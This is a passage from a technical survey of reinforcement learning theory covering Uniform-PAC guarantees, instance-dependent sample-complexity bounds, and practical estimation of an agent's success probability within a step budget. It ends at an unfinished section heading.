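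The PAC bound from this argument grows as 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Knowing ε in advance also helps. On any given bandit, an algorithm that knows ε can keep its expected number of mistakes to order log(1/ε). Sukenik and Merlis show that if an algorithm has low regret on every bandit and a finite expected number of mistakes at every ε, that number has to grow at least about as fast as 1/ε as ε shrinks. They show this only for bandits and leave MDPs to future work.

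### Counting mistakes at every accuracy

Dann and colleagues proposed a guarantee called Uniform-PAC that avoids the weaknesses of both regret and ordinary PAC bounds. Let N(ε) be the number of episodes in an infinite run with a shortfall above ε. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ) for all ε > 0 at once,

where F is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The algorithm receives δ but not ε. It can't stop learning once its policy is good enough, because it would then exceed the bound at some smaller ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfalls therefore converge to zero.

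A regret bound follows by adding up the mistakes at every accuracy. Let N_T(x) be the number of the first T episodes with a shortfall above x. An episode with a shortfall of 0.3 counts towards N_T(x) for every x from 0 to 0.3, so it contributes exactly 0.3 to the integral of N_T. Therefore

R(T) = ∫₀^∞ N_T(x) dx.

Suppose the algorithm guarantees N(ε) ≤ C/ε². N_T(x) is then at most C/x², and it can't exceed T either. The two limits are equal at x = √(C/T). Using T below this point and C/x² above it gives

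R(T) ≤ T · √(C/T) + ∫_√(C/T)^∞ (C/x²) dx = √(CT) + √(CT) = 2√(CT).

With C = 1 and a million episodes, the bound is 2,000, about a tenth of the 19,000 for explore-then-commit. Mistake bounds usually contain logarithms of 1/ε, which add logarithms of T to the regret. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* uses this conversion to obtain a regret bound from every Uniform-PAC result it covers.

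A deterministic Uniform-PAC algorithm has a finite mistake bound at every ε and regret of order √T. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, while the theorem concerns expected regret, which includes the runs where the bound fails. In bandit Y, a Uniform-PAC agent with δ = 0.05 may settle on the worse arm in up to 5 percent of runs. This could add as much as 0.0025 per pull to its expected regret, or 2,500 after a million pulls. Setting δ to 1/T prevents this, but only up to a T chosen in advance.

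### UBEV and the iterated logarithm

Dann and colleagues also presented the first Uniform-PAC algorithm for episodic MDPs, called UBEV. Like UCBVI, it plans with bonuses. It adds φ to the estimated reward of each action and (H − t)φ to the estimated value of the next state, where t is the current step of the episode. It also limits both sums to the highest values they could possibly have. The bonus is

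φ = √([2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)]/n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. (For n below 3, the algorithm replaces ln ln n with 0.)

The confidence intervals have to hold at every n at once, as they do in a valid stopping rule, so a width proportional to 1/√n is too narrow.

A simple solution is to allow the interval at n tries to fail with probability proportional to δ/n². These probabilities add up to a multiple of δ, and the width becomes proportional to √(ln n/n). This is wasteful because the average after 1,001 tries is almost the same as after 1,000. We can instead group the tries into blocks from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and give the jth block a single share of δ proportional to δ/j². The first n tries fall into only about log₂ n blocks, so ln ln n replaces ln n in the width. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no slower-growing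 term would work for all n.

For the ten-step corridor with δ = 0.05, the expression in square brackets is 13.5 after 100 tries of an action and only 15.7 after a million, so keeping the intervals valid indefinitely widens them very little.

After T episodes and n tries of an action, UCBVI's interval for that action has a width of about √(ln T/n). If the agent stops trying an action, n stays the same while T grows, so the interval widens. After 1,000 tries, its width is 0.12 when T is a million and 0.17 when T is a trillion. Eventually the action looks promising enough to try again, and this happens infinitely often. The width of UBEV's interval for an action changes only when the agent tries that action. A width of √(ln n/n) would also be enough for a Uniform-PAC guarantee, but UBEV's narrower intervals let it learn faster.

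The proof divides δ into nine equal shares. It assigns two each to the estimated rewards, the next-state values and the individual transition probabilities, and one to the total error in each set of transition probabilities. The last two cover the chance that the agent reaches some state far less often than expected.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes at every ε is then at most

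(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S),

apart from constants and logarithms. For ε below 1/(S²A), this is within a factor of H of the lower bound that Dann and colleagues give, SAH³/ε². The regret is at most of order H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), again ignoring logarithms, which exceeds the best worst-case rate by a factor of √H when T is large. The constants are large too. For the ten-step corridor with ε = 0.5, they put the bound above a billion mistakes even without the logarithms.

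In practice, UBEV learned much faster than this. Dann and colleagues compared it with other optimistic algorithms on random MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, three actions and ten-step episodes. UBEV learned significantly faster than a version of UCBVI that differed essentially only in the width of its intervals. Three older PAC algorithms would not have changed their policies in 10 million episodes with five states, so Dann and colleagues had to shorten the algorithms' waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 or a million, which invalidated their guarantees. The published comparison shows a single run for each size, but repetitions with other random seeds gave similar results.

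### Severe mistakes late in the run

Uniform-PAC limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them. If N(ε) ≤ 100/ε², the agent may still lose one unit of reward in each of up to 100 episodes, and one of those episodes could come after a billion good ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unacceptable in clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatments as the evidence grows.

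The uniform last-iterate guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in episode t is at most some function of t for all t at once. The best possible rate in the worst case is about 1/√t. If the shortfall in episode t is at most c/√t, no mistake at accuracy ε can occur after episode c²/ε², so the guarantee implies Uniform-PAC. The user can also stop at any time and keep the latest policy instead of drawing one at random. With c = 1, the policy from episode 100 is within 0.1 of the best.

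In bandits, algorithms that permanently eliminate arms achieve this rate. Liu and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms can't, even though some of them have nearly optimal Uniform-PAC bounds. An optimistic agent may stop pulling a bad arm when that arm's upper confidence bound is only slightly above the best arm's true average. It then pulls the best arm for a very long time, until the best arm's upper bound falls below the bad arm's, and returns to the bad arm. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for episodic MDPs eliminates policies and achieves a nearly optimal rate. Like Uniform-PAC, its guarantee can fail completely with probability δ.

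### Large state spaces and unbroken runs

UBEV keeps separate counts for every state and action, which is impossible when there are too many states. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gave the first Uniform-PAC algorithms for agents that describe states and actions by a limited number of features and learn a weight for each feature. It left open what the matching lower bounds are and which algorithms are near-optimal.

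*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends the guarantee to more general classes of models. The eluder dimension measures roughly how many times in a row an agent can mispredict a new observation even though its model fits everything it has seen so far.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes that a weighted sum of d features gives the value of every action under every policy, and that each action has a fixed outcome. Its algorithm makes at most about d²H⁶/ε² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, this is about 10 billion. The bound covers only shortfalls larger than ε plus a fixed amount. If that amount is above zero, the agent may stay that far below the optimum forever, and its regret may grow in proportion to T.

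All these results require the true values or the true model to fit the agent's chosen form at least approximately. Dann and colleagues called learning without this assumption a major open challenge that theory must address to be useful for large practical systems.

They also left open how to extend Uniform-PAC to a single run without episodes. For discounted rewards, one could count mistakes as Kakade does and require a bound for every ε at once. The integral above would then bound discounted regret.

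But the episodic proofs don't provide such a bound. As *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, an episode can be near-optimal as a whole and still contain steps that are not. In the corridor with the pit, a policy that would stay in the pit forever is near-optimal from state 1. If the agent falls in during an unbroken run, every step it spends there under that policy is a mistake. Mistake bounds for discounted runs, such as the one in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019), apply to one ε at a time.

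## Worst-case bounds and the difficulty of a particular problem

Most of the bounds so far hold for every MDP of a given size, so the hardest MDP determines them. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) compares two MDPs of the same size that differ in difficulty, although a worst-case bound gives the same number of episodes for both. In the first, actions have fixed outcomes and a single path gives far more reward than any other, so a few episodes should be enough to recognise it. In the second, all actions give the same reward, but the agent doesn't know this and can't certify any policy until it has measured the others to within ε.

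Two approaches are more informative than a worst-case bound. One is to calculate the success probability for the particular MDP, as Zhang and colleagues do for chains. The other is to prove instance-dependent bounds, which depend on features of the MDP. The success probability measures how likely the learner is to have found a good policy, which is different from how long it takes to certify one. If all actions earn the same reward, every policy is optimal, so the success probability is 1 almost immediately, even if certification takes a long time.

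### Gaps and reachability

Instance-dependent bounds mostly use two features. One is the gap of an action, which is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

Δ_h(s,a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a),

where h is the step of the episode and Q*_h(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s at that step and then following the best policy. Ruling out an action takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries. In a bandit with ten arms and ε = 0.01, the worst-case number of pulls is of order 10/ε², or 100,000. If the best arm leads all the others by 0.5, about 4 pulls per arm are enough, or 40 in total. (Both numbers leave out constants and the factor ln(1/δ).)

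The other feature is how easily the agent can reach a state. If W is the highest probability with which any policy reaches a state in an episode, collecting n visits takes at least n/W episodes on average. But states that are hard to reach also matter less, because an error of x there adds at most W·x to the error from the start. The agent therefore only needs an accuracy of ε/W at that state, which takes about W²/ε² visits, or W/ε² episodes under the policy that reaches it most often. With ε = 0.1, that is about 100 episodes for a state the agent can always reach and one episode for a state it can reach 1 percent of the time.

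### A detour that pays only in information

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) uses a small MDP with two-step episodes to show that low regret and fast identification can conflict. In the start state, going left gives a reward of 1 and usually leads to room 1, but leads to room 2 with probability p. Going right gives no reward and always leads to room 2. Each room contains two arms. We can use the earlier arms, which give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and set p = 0.01.

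Going left is clearly better, but the optimal policy also has to choose the better arm in both rooms. If the agent makes 400 pulls in each room, split equally between the arms, it identifies both better arms in about 96 percent of runs.

| First move | Episodes needed | Reward given up for tests and detours |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 40,000 | 40 |
| Right 400 times, then left | about 800 | 440 |

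To keep regret low, an agent should go left and wait, because testing the worse arm in room 2 adds 0.1 to its regret if it arrives there by chance and 1.1 if it makes a detour.

A lower bound on regret makes this comparison precise. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in terms of "confusing" MDPs. These look identical to the real MDP as long as the agent follows the real one's optimal policy, but a different policy is best in them. The agent has to rule them out, and it loses the least reward by using the exploration policy with the lowest ratio of reward lost to information gained. Over K episodes, regret grows at least as fast as this lowest ratio times ln K. For the worse arm in room 2, the ratio is about 4.9 if the agent waits and 54 if it makes detours. Waiting therefore loses one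 eleventh as much reward per unit of information, but it is 100 times slower.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version for any learner whose expected regret after K episodes is at most C₁K^α + C₂, with α below 1. Each detour costs about 1, so the regret bound also limits the number of detours. The learner visits room 2 at most about pK + C₁K^α + C₂ times, and it needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ₂² visits, where Δ₂ is the gap between the arms there. If most visits happen by chance, the number of episodes has to be of order

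ln(1/δ)/(pΔ₂²).

The condition matters when p is very small. A learner that used its whole regret allowance of √K on detours could collect 400 visits in about 24,000 episodes instead of 40,000 when p = 0.01, and in about 148,000 instead of four million when p = 0.0001. The conflict is therefore most severe for learners with the lowest regret.

*Beyond No Regret* also describes a version with many rooms, in which the best first action leads to room i with probability about 2^−i and each other action leads directly to one particular room. With 30 rooms, an agent that always takes the best first action sees the last room about once in a billion episodes. The paper concludes that low-regret learners need exponentially many episodes here, while direct exploration needs only polynomially many. This conclusion seems too strong for a learner whose regret may grow as √K, since it could visit each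 room deliberately and still finish in a polynomial number of episodes.

The conflict also depends on what the user wants. Like the pit in the corridor, room 2 hardly affects the value from the start state, because choosing the wrong arm there lowers that value by only 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001. Room 2 matters only if ε is smaller than 0.001 or if the policy has to be good from every state.

This is consistent with the worst-case results, where essentially the same exploration rule is near-optimal for both regret and identification. In the hardest episodic MDPs, all untested options look alike and each wrong one loses only about 2ε, so an agent can test them all without losing much reward. In a particular MDP, however, the informative states and actions may be ones with low reward, and the agent then has to choose between low regret and fast identification.

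### A measure of difficulty

Wagenmaker and colleagues combine gaps and reachability in a measure called the gap-visitation complexity. If every state has a single best action at every step, the number for finding the optimal policy is

C*(M) = Σ_h min over π, max over (s,a) of 1/(w_h^π(s,a) · Δ_h(s,a)²),

where w_h^π(s,a) is the probability that exploration policy π takes action a in state s at step h. For the best action, Δ is its lead over the second best. The maximum picks out the pair that takes longest to settle, and the minimum chooses the exploration policy that deals with it fastest.

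In the example with two rooms, the best exploration policy goes left and right about equally often and tries each arm in about a quarter of episodes. The second step then contributes about 1/(0.25 · 0.01) = 400, and the first step contributes 2. If the agent always goes left, it tries each arm in room 2 in 0.5 percent of episodes, and the second step contributes 20,000.

For a given ε, the measure becomes

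C(M,ε) = Σ_h min over π, max over (s,a) of min{1/(w·Δ²), W²/(w·ε²)} + H²·|OPT(ε)|/ε²,

where w and Δ are as before and W is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state at that step. If several actions tie for best, their Δ is zero and the ε term applies. OPT(ε) is the set of state-action pairs, counted separately for each step, whose gap multiplied by W is at most 3ε. The agent can't eliminate these actions cheaply, so it has to measure them well enough to be sure that its final policy is good.

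The algorithm MOCA finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ within about

H² · C(M,ε) · ln(1/δ) + (a polynomial in S, A, H and logarithms)/ε

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors in the first term. C(M,ε) never exceeds H³SA/ε², so for small ε MOCA is at most about a factor of H² worse than the best worst-case rate.

MOCA works backwards from the last step of the episode and treats each state as a bandit problem. It tries an action, follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps, and eliminates actions that earn clearly too little. To reach the states it needs, it temporarily replaces the real rewards with 1 for every state-action pair it still has to visit and 0 for all others, then runs a low-regret algorithm. Low regret no longer conflicts with exploration, because the agent earns reward only by reaching pairs it still has to visit.

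### When optimism is enough

Tirinzoni and colleagues asked how well an optimistic agent can do on a particular MDP despite this conflict. They prove that BPI-UCRL needs at most about

H⁴ · Σ ln(1/δ)/(p_min · max(Δ̃, ε)²)

episodes, where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. Here p_min is the lowest non-zero probability with which any deterministic policy reaches the pair at that step. For the arms in room 2 it is 0.01, so the bound includes the long wait. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that optimistic agents can't avoid this factor in general.

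If every action has a fixed outcome, a deterministic policy reaches a state either always or never. The factor p_min is then 1 for every state the agent can reach, and optimism no longer causes a long wait. If the agent knows the outcomes are fixed, the bound is within a factor of H³ of the lower bound for such MDPs. For ten-step episodes this factor is 1,000, so "near-optimal" refers mainly to how the bound depends on the gaps.

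The gap Δ̃ in this bound can also be much larger than Δ. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the right door it can earn 0.9, and behind the left door it finds two actions that earn 0.30 and 0.29. Telling those two actions apart takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000 tries, and MOCA's bound includes these tries if ε is small enough. But any policy that uses the left door loses at least 0.6, which is the loss Δ̃ measures, so the agent can rule out both actions after about 1/0.6², or 3 tries. MOCA's bound is better when some states are hard to reach by chance, and the bound for BPI-UCRL is better when many close decisions lie on routes with low reward.

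Tirinzoni and colleagues also prove that the difficulty of identifying a good policy can't be inferred from the regret. In their example many actions are optimal, so an agent soon earns nearly the maximum reward. With a billion state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a regret minimiser brings its average regret below εδ within about 4 million episodes. A policy drawn at random from those episodes is within ε of optimal with probability 0.95. But any algorithm that guarantees this accuracy and confidence in every MDP needs at least 10 billion episodes on the same problem, because it has to rule out the possibility that an untested action is better.

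### Cheap to explore, but not for an optimist

In the example with two rooms, waiting is slow but keeps regret low. Optimism can also cause unnecessary regret. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies environments where invalid actions end the episode and one try reveals whether an action is valid.

In the example, one of many first actions earns the full reward H. Some of the others are invalid and earn nothing. The rest lead to a chain of states that gives a reward of 1 per step, and at the end of the chain the agent can test one candidate for the best first action. An episode through the chain earns at least H − 2, so each test there loses at most 2 in reward, while a failed test in the start state loses H.

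Suppose there are 1,000 first actions, half of the wrong ones are invalid, and H is 100. An agent that plans its exploration finds the chain after about two tries and then tests the remaining candidates at the end of the chain. It loses about 1,100 on average before it finds the best action. An optimistic agent assumes that every untried first action earns 100. The chain offers at most 99, so the agent does all its testing in the start state and never returns to the chain. It loses about 25,000.

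Reboul and colleagues prove that the same optimistic algorithm is optimal in the worst case. The hardest environments have no chain, so no algorithm does better than trying the actions one by one.

### Lower bounds, and algorithms that reach them

An upper bound such as MOCA's doesn't show whether a better algorithm could do with fewer episodes. Al-Marjani and colleagues proved the first instance-dependent lower bound for episodic MDPs in general. For exact identification, when all optimal policies visit the same state-action pairs equally often, it is

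E[τ] ≥ 2 · min over ρ, max over π of Σ (p^π − p*)²/(ρ · Δ(π)²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

Here τ is the number of episodes, and the sum runs over all combinations of step, state and action. For each combination, p^π, p* and ρ are the probabilities that a competing policy π, the optimal policy and the exploration policy, respectively, take that action in that state at that step. Δ(π) is the value that π loses from the start relative to the optimal policy. The formula assumes normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1; for another variance, the result is multiplied by that variance.

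The proof uses the smallest change in the rewards, with the transitions fixed, that would make π better than the optimal policy. The agent must collect enough data to detect this change. State-action pairs that both policies visit equally often can be left out of the analysis, because changing their rewards would affect both policies' values equally.

With a variance of 0.245, the bound for the two rooms is about 830 episodes at δ = 0.05. This is close to the 800 episodes of the agent that makes detours. If the agent always goes left, the same formula gives about 42,000 episodes.

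For ε above zero, Al-Marjani and colleagues prove a similar lower bound that holds in the limit as δ approaches 0. They compare it with the upper bound for PEDEL, an algorithm from *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022). If the best policy is clearly ahead of all others or ε isn't small, the main term of PEDEL's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor that depends only on H. But PEDEL keeps a list of all deterministic policies, about 10³⁰ of them for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and ten-step episodes. Al-Marjani and colleagues therefore asked whether an algorithm that runs in reasonable time could come close to the lower bound.

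*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) gives a partial answer with an algorithm called PIPS. Before each episode, the agent computes the best policy for its estimated MDP. It then draws MDPs from a widened posterior distribution until it finds one in which that policy isn't optimal. This "challenger" shows what the agent might still be wrong about, and an online learning algorithm uses it to guide exploration. Computing time per episode grows only as S²AH.

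PIPS achieves the best possible rate for exact identification as δ approaches 0, if there is only one optimal policy. Kone and Jamieson's lower bound also allows for errors about the transitions, so it is at least as high as the bound that varies only the rewards. In their experiments, PIPS needed fewer episodes and less computing time than earlier algorithms. They suggest a modification for ε above zero, but their optimality result doesn't cover it. The best rate for moderate values of δ is also unknown.

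The corresponding problem for regret is also open. Boone and colleagues present an algorithm that draws one MDP from the posterior before each episode. If the best policy for this MDP looks suboptimal in the estimated MDP, the agent explores with a fixed policy π₀; otherwise it follows the policy that looks best in the estimated MDP. Its regret grows as ln K times a constant that depends on how much reward π₀ loses and how much information it provides. To match the lower bound, the agent would have to find the best exploration policy as it learns, and no practical algorithm is known to do this for episodic MDPs in general.

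Zamir and colleagues point out that the best worst-case guarantees for identification still exceed the lower bound by logarithmic factors.

### The price of adapting to the problem

Like the chain formulas, instance-dependent bounds contain quantities that are unknown before the run. Anyone who knew all the gaps would already know the optimal policy. MOCA doesn't need these quantities and has its own stopping rule, but the user can't tell in advance how long the run will take.

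The bounds also contain terms that grow more slowly as ε shrinks but can be very large. MOCA first has to learn how to reach each state, which takes on the order of S³A²H⁴ · (log₂(1/δ))³ episodes even for states that are easy to reach. Ignoring constants, this is about 3 billion episodes with 10 states, 2 actions, ten-step episodes and δ = 0.05, while the worst-case rate for ε = 0.1 is only about 6 million. For the two rooms, the same term is about 140,000 episodes, more than the 40,000 an agent needs if it always goes left and waits.

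## Measuring and predicting success within a budget in practice

When a bound is too loose to plan with, researchers can run the learner many times and count how often it succeeds. This takes far more steps than a single run, so several have looked for ways to predict the outcome instead.

### Counting successes

To estimate a success probability, one runs the learner N times in the same MDP with the same settings and budget, changing only the random seed, and divides the number of successes by N. If the true success probability is P, the estimate has a standard error of

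√(P(1 − P)/N).

If the true probability of success within the budget is P = 0.5, the standard error of the measured success rate is 16 percentage points with 10 runs, 7 with 50 and 1.6 with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 runs to check their chain formulas.

If every run succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. A learner with failure probability δ succeeds N times in a row with probability (1 − δ)^N. Ruling out a failure probability above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence therefore takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out one above 1 percent takes 299.

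Comparing two settings can take even more runs. With the two arms whose reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the success probability is 0.84 after 100 pulls and 0.90 after 161. An experiment would need about 490 runs at each budget, or about 128,000 pulls in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level.

Counting successes also requires a test for success. Checking whether a policy is within ε of optimal requires the optimal value, which is easy to compute in a small test MDP but usually unknown in a real task. A user can choose a practical criterion instead, such as reaching the goal or passing a certain score.

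### What an average error hides

Many experiments report the average error of the output policies instead of the share of runs that succeed. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows M reward functions in advance and must output a near-optimal policy for each. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm succeeds for all M within about SAH³ · log M/ε² episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

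One experiment tested budgets from 512 to 131,072 episodes on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions, six-step episodes and 16 reward functions. The error measure was the largest error across the 16 reward functions in each run, averaged over 12 runs. Another experiment estimated how many episodes it took to bring this average, taken over eight runs, down to 0.1.

Two learners can both have an average error of 0.1 over eight runs, one with no error in seven runs and 0.8 in the eighth, the other with 0.11 in seven runs and 0.03 in the eighth. With ε = 0.1, the first learner succeeds in seven runs and the second in only one.

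A small number of runs is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens in 5 percent of runs is absent from all 12 runs with probability 0.54. Chen and Zhang calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the original 12 runs, which can't produce a failure that none of those runs had. They note that the intervals describe the variation between runs and do not test the PAC guarantee.

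Each run also used a new random MDP, so even the share of successful runs would have been an average over many environments. That average could hide a type of environment in which the learner always fails.

### Three uses for a prediction

Zhang and colleagues propose using a success probability calculated in advance to set exploration parameters, decide what to do after a failed run, and compare the difficulty of tasks. All three uses require some knowledge of the environment, though a learner would be unnecessary if the environment were fully known.

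The formulas are most useful when the user knows the structure of a task but not the right actions. In a chain, the success probability is the same whichever action leads forward in each state, so the user can calculate it from the number of stages, the rewards and how reliably the right action works.

**Setting parameters.** Without a formula, users typically try a range of values, such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 for the rate of random actions in ε-greedy. A formula replaces these trials with a calculation, but its result depends on the inputs. Suppose a user tests "forward" 20 times in the first state of a 40-state chain and it succeeds six times. The estimate of its success probability p is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.1. A traverse probability of 0.95 requires m = 19 if p is 0.3, but 63 if p is 0.1 and 10 if p is 0.5. The test also doesn't measure p in the later states, which the agent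 hasn't reached.

**Diagnosing a failed run.** Zhang and colleagues attribute a failure to bad luck if the calculated success probability was high, and otherwise to too few steps, a poor parameter setting or a poor representation of the problem. But a failure is evidence that the calculation was wrong. Suppose the user chose m = 19 for the 40-state chain and considered p = 0.3 and p = 0.2 equally likely. The agent fails to traverse the chain with probability 0.043 if p = 0.3 and 0.43 if p = 0.2, so after one failure the odds are ten to one that p is 0.2. Another run with the same settings would then succeed with probability 0.60, compared with 0.957 if p were known to be 0.3.

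After the run, the user can estimate p better than before, because the agent has recorded how often "forward" worked in every state it passed. These counts would usually be enough to tell whether p is closer to 0.2 or 0.3, but not whether the states beyond the one where the agent got stuck are any harder.

One task is harder than another if it needs a larger budget to reach the same success probability, with the best parameters for each. Which task is harder can depend on the budget. Suppose task A has two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and task B has arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 but takes 100 steps to reach. With 50 steps, the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.76 in A and has to guess in B. With 200 steps, the probability is 0.92 in A and above 0.999 in B. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the whole curve of success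 probability against budget, over the range of budgets available to the user.

The comparison also depends on the exploration strategy. An environment can look difficult only because the agent explores it in an inefficient order.

### Collecting the same data in fewer steps

In their 2019 paper on planned exploration, which introduced the tower of bandits, Zhang and colleagues record the tries an agent still has to make in a demand matrix D, with one entry for each state and action. The exploration cost C is the expected number of steps until all entries are zero, and the lowest possible cost satisfies

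C(D; s, a) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s,a) · min over a′ of C(D′; s′, a′),

where D′ is the matrix after the try. The cost is zero once no demands remain. Their algorithm, Value Iteration for Exploration Cost, starts from that case and works up to larger demands.

The algorithm has to consider every matrix between zero and the user's demands. For the five-state corridor with m = 10, that is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion matrices. With one try per action (m = 1), there are only 1,024.

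The paper identifies two reasons why common strategies waste steps. In a "distance trap", the agent explores a nearby area first because discounting makes distant ones less attractive, even if it would pass through the nearby area on its way back from the distant one. In a "reward trap", a reward the agent already knows draws it away from places it still has to explore. In the tower, R-MAX falls into the distance trap. An ε-greedy agent can fall into both. If it finds a reward on the ground floor of a five-floor tower and takes random actions at a rate of 0.1, it reaches the top on about one trip in 160,000.

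The tower also shows that a mistake bound can be a poor predictor of the number of steps. Mormax's bound grows more slowly with the number of states than R-MAX's, but Mormax explores the tower in the same order and takes just as many steps.

How much planning helps depends on the environment. In a 40-state chain where "back" always leads to the start, planning saves almost no steps, because each test of "back" requires a separate walk from the start, in whatever order the tests are done. Planning also doesn't identify which demands lead to a high success probability. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the best demand matrix would require full knowledge of the MDP.

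### When deep reinforcement learning succeeds

The chain formulas describe an agent that counts its tries of each action in each state. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether theory can predict the performance of two common deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. They define sample complexity directly by a success probability:

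N = the smallest n for which P(the policy after n steps is optimal from the start state) ≥ 1/2.

To estimate N, they run the algorithm several times, record when each run first finds an optimal policy, and take the median.

Laidlaw and colleagues' test set, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic MDPs based on Atari games, levels from the Procgen game benchmark and MiniGrid mazes. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state and transition, in some cases tens of millions of them, so they could compute the optimal values and the theoretical bounds exactly. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the MDPs and DQN in 117.

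"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" reports that an agent can often find the best action by comparing the average return from each action when it acts randomly afterwards. This method finds the best action at every step in 104 of the paper's 155 MDPs. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Choosing the first action by its average reward when all later actions are random fails in the five-state corridor. Suppose the moves never slip and an episode has ten steps. The agent earns 0.51 on average if it goes back and then acts randomly, but 0.42 if it goes forward first, so it would wrongly go back. If it compares sequences of three actions followed by random ones, the best sequence that starts with "forward" earns 0.68 on average and the best that starts with "back" earns 0.59, so it would correctly go forward.

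Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called GORP. At each step of the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions m times, acts randomly for the rest of the episode, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average. With A actions and H steps per episode, this takes

H² · A^k · m = H² · A^E steps, where E = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest E for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2. It is about as long as the episode in a combination lock that rewards only one sequence. It is much shorter if every correct action earns a reward, even if the agent receives all the rewards at the end.

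For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The table shows how well five bounds predict PPO's results. The first two columns cover the MDPs that PPO solved, and the last column shows how often each bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds within five million steps.

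| Bound based on | Rank correlation with actual steps | Median factor between bound and actual steps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration, S·A·H steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

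The bound for optimistic exploration is closest in size but ranks the tasks poorly, which makes sense because PPO explores randomly. The effective horizon ranks them about as well as DQN's actual number of steps does.

The accuracy figures make the predictions of success look better than they are. Always predicting that PPO succeeds would be right in 61 percent of cases. For DQN, the effective horizon is again right in 86 percent of cases, but always predicting success would be right in 75 percent, and two of the older bounds reach 85 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the cut-off for each bound to maximize accuracy on the same 155 MDPs they used to measure it.

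In 77 versions of the mazes with extra rewards to guide the agent, the effective horizon predicted the change in the number of steps with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Three of the other bounds can't predict any change because they don't depend on the rewards.

Computing the effective horizon requires a complete table of the MDP, so it is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them. It also does not account for generalisation between similar states, and the tests cover only deterministic environments. The definition of N is lenient, since most users would want a success probability well above one half.

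### Trying again

One way to get from one half to a higher probability is to run the learner again. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.5, at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability 0.97. In the 40-state chain, R-MAX with m = 10 completes a traverse with probability 0.33, so at least one of five independent runs completes it with probability 0.86.

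Allowing up to five runs multiplies the budget by up to five. If a wrong action moves the agent back one state and the large reward repeats, a complete run with m = 10 takes about 1,800 steps, so five take about 9,200. A single run with m = 19 takes 3,400 steps and completes the traverse with probability 0.957. Runs that get stuck end sooner, but raising m is still better if the budget must cover the worst case. After a failure, raising m and continuing also takes fewer steps than starting over, because the agent keeps its data and only adds tries where it needs them.

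Restarting makes sense when a run can't recover. Some learners never return to an action they have rejected, so extra steps can't correct a wrong rejection.

The user must also be able to tell which runs succeeded. This is easy if success only means reaching a goal. Otherwise, the user has to test the output policies, which takes additional episodes, and the policy that scores best may still not be near-optimal.

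The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose p = 0.33 is an average over two cases the user can't tell apart. Half the time the representation is adequate and each run succeeds with probability 0.66, and half the time it is inadequate and every run fails. The probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is then 0.50, while the formula gives 0.86.

### Splitting one budget

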